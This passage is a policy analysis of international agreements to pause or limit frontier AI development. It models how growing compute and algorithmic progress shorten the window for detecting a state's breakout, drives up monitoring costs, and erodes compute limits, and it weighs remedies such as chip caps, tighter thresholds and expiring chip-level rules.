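### Critics who reject such treaties

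Some governments and researchers object to the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. His government fears that a treaty would slow American companies and give foreign officials power over them. The US-China dialogue and the White House accord of 2026 are consistent with that position, because neither gives an international body any authority.

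The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation for different reasons. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, and they expect the knowledge needed to build it to spread too. They argue that controlling that knowledge would require intrusive surveillance and leave a few companies or governments in charge, so that a failure at one of them could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences where people use AI, for example by making computer systems harder to attack.

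MIRI doubts that defences would be ready in time. Engineers may eventually secure important computer networks, but attackers could have the advantage for a while, and biological weapons may remain easier to use than to defend against. MIRI also accepts that governments could abuse central chip sites and records of researchers' work, but argues that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would concentrate power far more.

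That argument compares the treaty with a future in which someone builds superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that future, so for them the alternative to the treaty is ordinary regulation, which needs neither a worldwide register of chips nor a right to attack data centres. Certification is easier to defend against their criticism because countries could begin with modest standards, but those standards might allow the training run that MIRI wants to prevent.

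## How long can an agreement hold while computing power keeps growing?

The halt that MIRI wants could last for decades. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China stop frontier development for only five years, from 2035 to 2040. Even in five years, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding ways to do more with them, so a limit that is strict when governments sign it may be loose by the time it expires.

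*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of the extra chips on a pause between two countries. A breakout is a party's secret or sudden return to restricted development. The response window is the time the other parties have to act before a breakout gives a decisive lead. The paper finds that this window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, to the point where the monitoring they need costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

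### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to get from 0 to 1 at full speed, and the follower starts six months behind. The follower's rate of progress is

dF_B/dt = a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·(F − F_B)

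where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up further (φ) as better AI helps with the research. The second term is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, 10.6% in Gan's example, and stops if the follower draws level.

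If the leader stops and the follower continues, diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. In a simpler version with constant research speed, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at that point, u is 4, and catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. In Gan's example, where diffusion supplies 81%, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

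If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but the stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts with more capacity and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, a change that looking only at the two countries' models would not reveal. The follower needs 12 months if it breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it breaks out a year later, and 5.74 months if it breaks out after two years.

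### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would keep to the pause. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply (C), 1.0 if both race (R), and 3.2 if it breaks out of the pause and the other fails to respond in time (T). A country therefore prefers a joint pause to a race but would most like to get away with cheating.

If a country cheats, monitoring exposes it at an average rate of m findings a month. It costs each country η for every unit of m. With a response window of w months, the chance that the other country finds out too late is e^(−mw). If it finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

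e^(−mw)·(T − R) ≤ C − R

or, rearranged, if m is at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to break out. A country will accept this much monitoring only if the cost, ηm, is no more than its gain from the agreement, C − R. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

If the two countries differ, the one that needs more monitoring sets the left side, and the one willing to pay for less monitoring sets the right side. In the example, ξ is 0.383, the gain is 1.5 and η is 27, so the window must be at least 6.89 months.

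| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then the planned end of the 36-month pause would be so close that the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, which they never have, so the agreement could not begin.

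Gan's standard of deterrence is low. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout has only a 32% chance of exposing it in time. That is enough because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement, but a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5. If governments see a successful breakout as a disaster, they would probably not accept this standard, and the agreement would fail much earlier.

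### Which numbers are assumptions

The shrinking window follows from the growth of compute, but the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. These include the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months the follower has to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that response time also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out the role of diffusion from them. The growth of compute is also an assumption, and if compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

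The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the example, a follower that cheated undetected for the whole 36 months would pass the leader's frozen level, but the leader would then restart and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The time a follower needs to overtake therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to gain a military advantage before its rival recovered.

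A greater danger from racing can prevent cooperation early in the pause, rather than simply making the agreement last longer. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join the race after a breakout, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

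### When the follower has as much compute

If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible. At half that cost, an agreement could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

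If the two countries are also equal in capability, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation cannot start. Near-equals may be more willing to sign, as the leader's entry condition suggested, but they have less time to catch each other cheating.

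Jurisdictional arbitrage makes this worse because a follower that rents chips in a non-party does more of its own research and catches up sooner, perhaps without adding any chips at home for inspectors to count. Better security at the leader's laboratories slows the follower by reducing diffusion. Halving diffusion would lengthen the 12-month catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3 months.

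### How better methods erode a compute limit

In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research during the pause. But researchers outside the agreement could continue, and so might those inside it if the agreement limited only large training runs. Their work would produce algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit within MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP after ln 100/ln r years.

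Estimates of r vary widely. The standard estimate, about 3, comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a figure of about 3, but bases it on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. It estimates how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within families of Meta's Llama, each trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. It credits the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Its central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year, but the range runs from 1 to 50, because one Llama family implies about 4 and another about 20.

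MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate at 16× to 60× per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes gains from the later stages of training. One commenter in the online discussion found 16× to 26× reasonable for benchmark scores but thought it overstated real progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower rate, about 1.6× per year, with the amount of data and the model size held fixed.

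| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study; *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.1 |

These studies do not all measure the same thing, so the table gives a range of possibilities rather than a consensus. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, an agreement that restricted only research on algorithms would not limit the gains from better data.

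A cap might itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, suggests that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the transformer model design and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more when training runs are larger. If an agreement stopped runs from growing, progress would probably be slower than in the past. But this would not help much with capabilities that developers had already reached, because small experiments could lead to ways of reproducing them with less computing power.

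*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways this progress undermines an agreement. Developers in monitored data centres could train dangerous models without exceeding the limit, and unmonitored groups of chips that are too small to matter at first could become large enough to train them too. Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After a year of threefold progress, the same chips could achieve the same result in eight months. If the trend continued long enough, a single gaming chip might be sufficient, and counting chips would no longer work.

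Developers can also use less compute by building on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and to fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A limit that counted only the final training run would leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

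### How long does the leaders' advantage last?

The leading developers are close in capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth model was a little over four months behind the first. For China, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a lag of about seven months, and Tom's Hardware puts Chinese open-weight models only months behind the American leaders. Gan's figure of six months is in the same range.

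Chips are much more concentrated than this. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. A follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute would need more than 14 months to match what the leader can do today, assuming its compute grows fourfold and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. This comparison is crude, because no country puts all its chips into one training run. Still, a lag of seven months suggests that Chinese developers also benefit from rented chips and from what they learn from the leaders.

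AI revenue is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (Wu and Ho, 2026), China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The American companies can therefore pay for more chips and may stay ahead for years, even though others match any given capability within a few months.

Aarne and Petrie find this reassuring because, they argue, better methods also help the developers with the most compute, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement would then have to govern only the most advanced models at any given time. This is a good argument for an agreement that sets safety rules while development continues, but it is much weaker for a pause, because the leaders stop while everyone else catches up.

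Open-weight models spread faster than Gan's diffusion term allows, because a country that downloads one gets the whole capability at once. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover nearly everyone able to push the frontier, but it would only briefly cover nearly everyone with a given dangerous capability. The table suggests that a country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute and no way to get more could reproduce today's frontier in roughly one to four years on most estimates. The two governments would have to bring such countries into the agreement, or keep chips from them, before then.

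### What could slow the clock?

#### Limiting chips and research

The most direct remedy is to stop the stock of chips from growing. In Gan's model, a follower whose research capacity stayed constant would need as long to catch up in month 24 as at the start, so the window would not shrink. Verifying such a cap should be easier than finding existing chips. As Barnett notes, a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas chips already sold may be anywhere.

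But a cap would hurt chipmakers and every company that wanted more compute to serve its customers, including those with no plans to train models. It also would not slow algorithmic progress. If that progress is threefold a year, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips doubles every seven and a half months, nearly as fast as compute does in Gan's example.

For this reason, Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well. MIRI's proposed interviews would not reach researchers who moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

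#### Lowering the limits

An agreement can also tighten its compute limit as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, it would have to lower the limit tenfold about every two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The EU can change such numbers quickly because, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without going back to the full Parliament. This would be harder under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, because any member with a promising project just under the old limit could block the new one.

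Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) shows that a fixed threshold covers more models every year, at an accelerating rate, because developers use more compute. Raising the threshold would keep the number of cases manageable, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. A regulator could use a low threshold for registration and a higher one for full inspections, although the low one would still bring in many small developers.

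Lowering a limit too late may not help at all. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett points out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to other countries that every copy is gone.

#### Cheaper monitoring and faster responses

In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by almost 13 months. The agreement also lasts longer if the leader can respond quickly. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if the leader needs a month to restart after a finding, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. A government could prepare by keeping a research team and a data centre ready, but its rival might take this for a breakout.

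The technology for cheap monitoring is immature. Devices that can tell training from other uses of a chip exist mainly as prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments. Gan's cost of monitoring also covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which may be the main reason a government refuses inspections.

#### Shared safety research

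An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's simulation, the requirement cuts the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same cut raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which shortens the required window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The extension holds as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

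Safety research that also made models more capable would help a country that was planning to break out.

#### Scheduled renewal

A short pause is easier to protect than a long one. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up cannot succeed during a nine-month pause, because the leader restarts first. The two countries could therefore agree on short terms and renew them. But if they renewed without a thorough inspection, a secret project could carry on into the next term. The terms would also have to shorten as compute grew, to less than 5.74 months by the end of the second year. Gan does not model repeated renewals, which might help because a country with more future terms to lose has more reason to comply.

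Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant devices for AI chips. Each device would enforce a set of rules that expired after, for example, three months. All the major powers would have to sign each new set, and a chip without valid rules would lock itself. This would force governments to keep the limits up to date, but any major power could threaten to shut down everyone's data centres by refusing to sign.

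To prevent that, one power's signature could be enough to extend the old rules. But a state might then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a majority for an extension, among other remedies. With only three powers, though, any two could then block extensions and make demands of the third. Even with the devices, governments would have to keep renegotiating which new chips must carry them, because a country able to make its own chips could stop fitting them.
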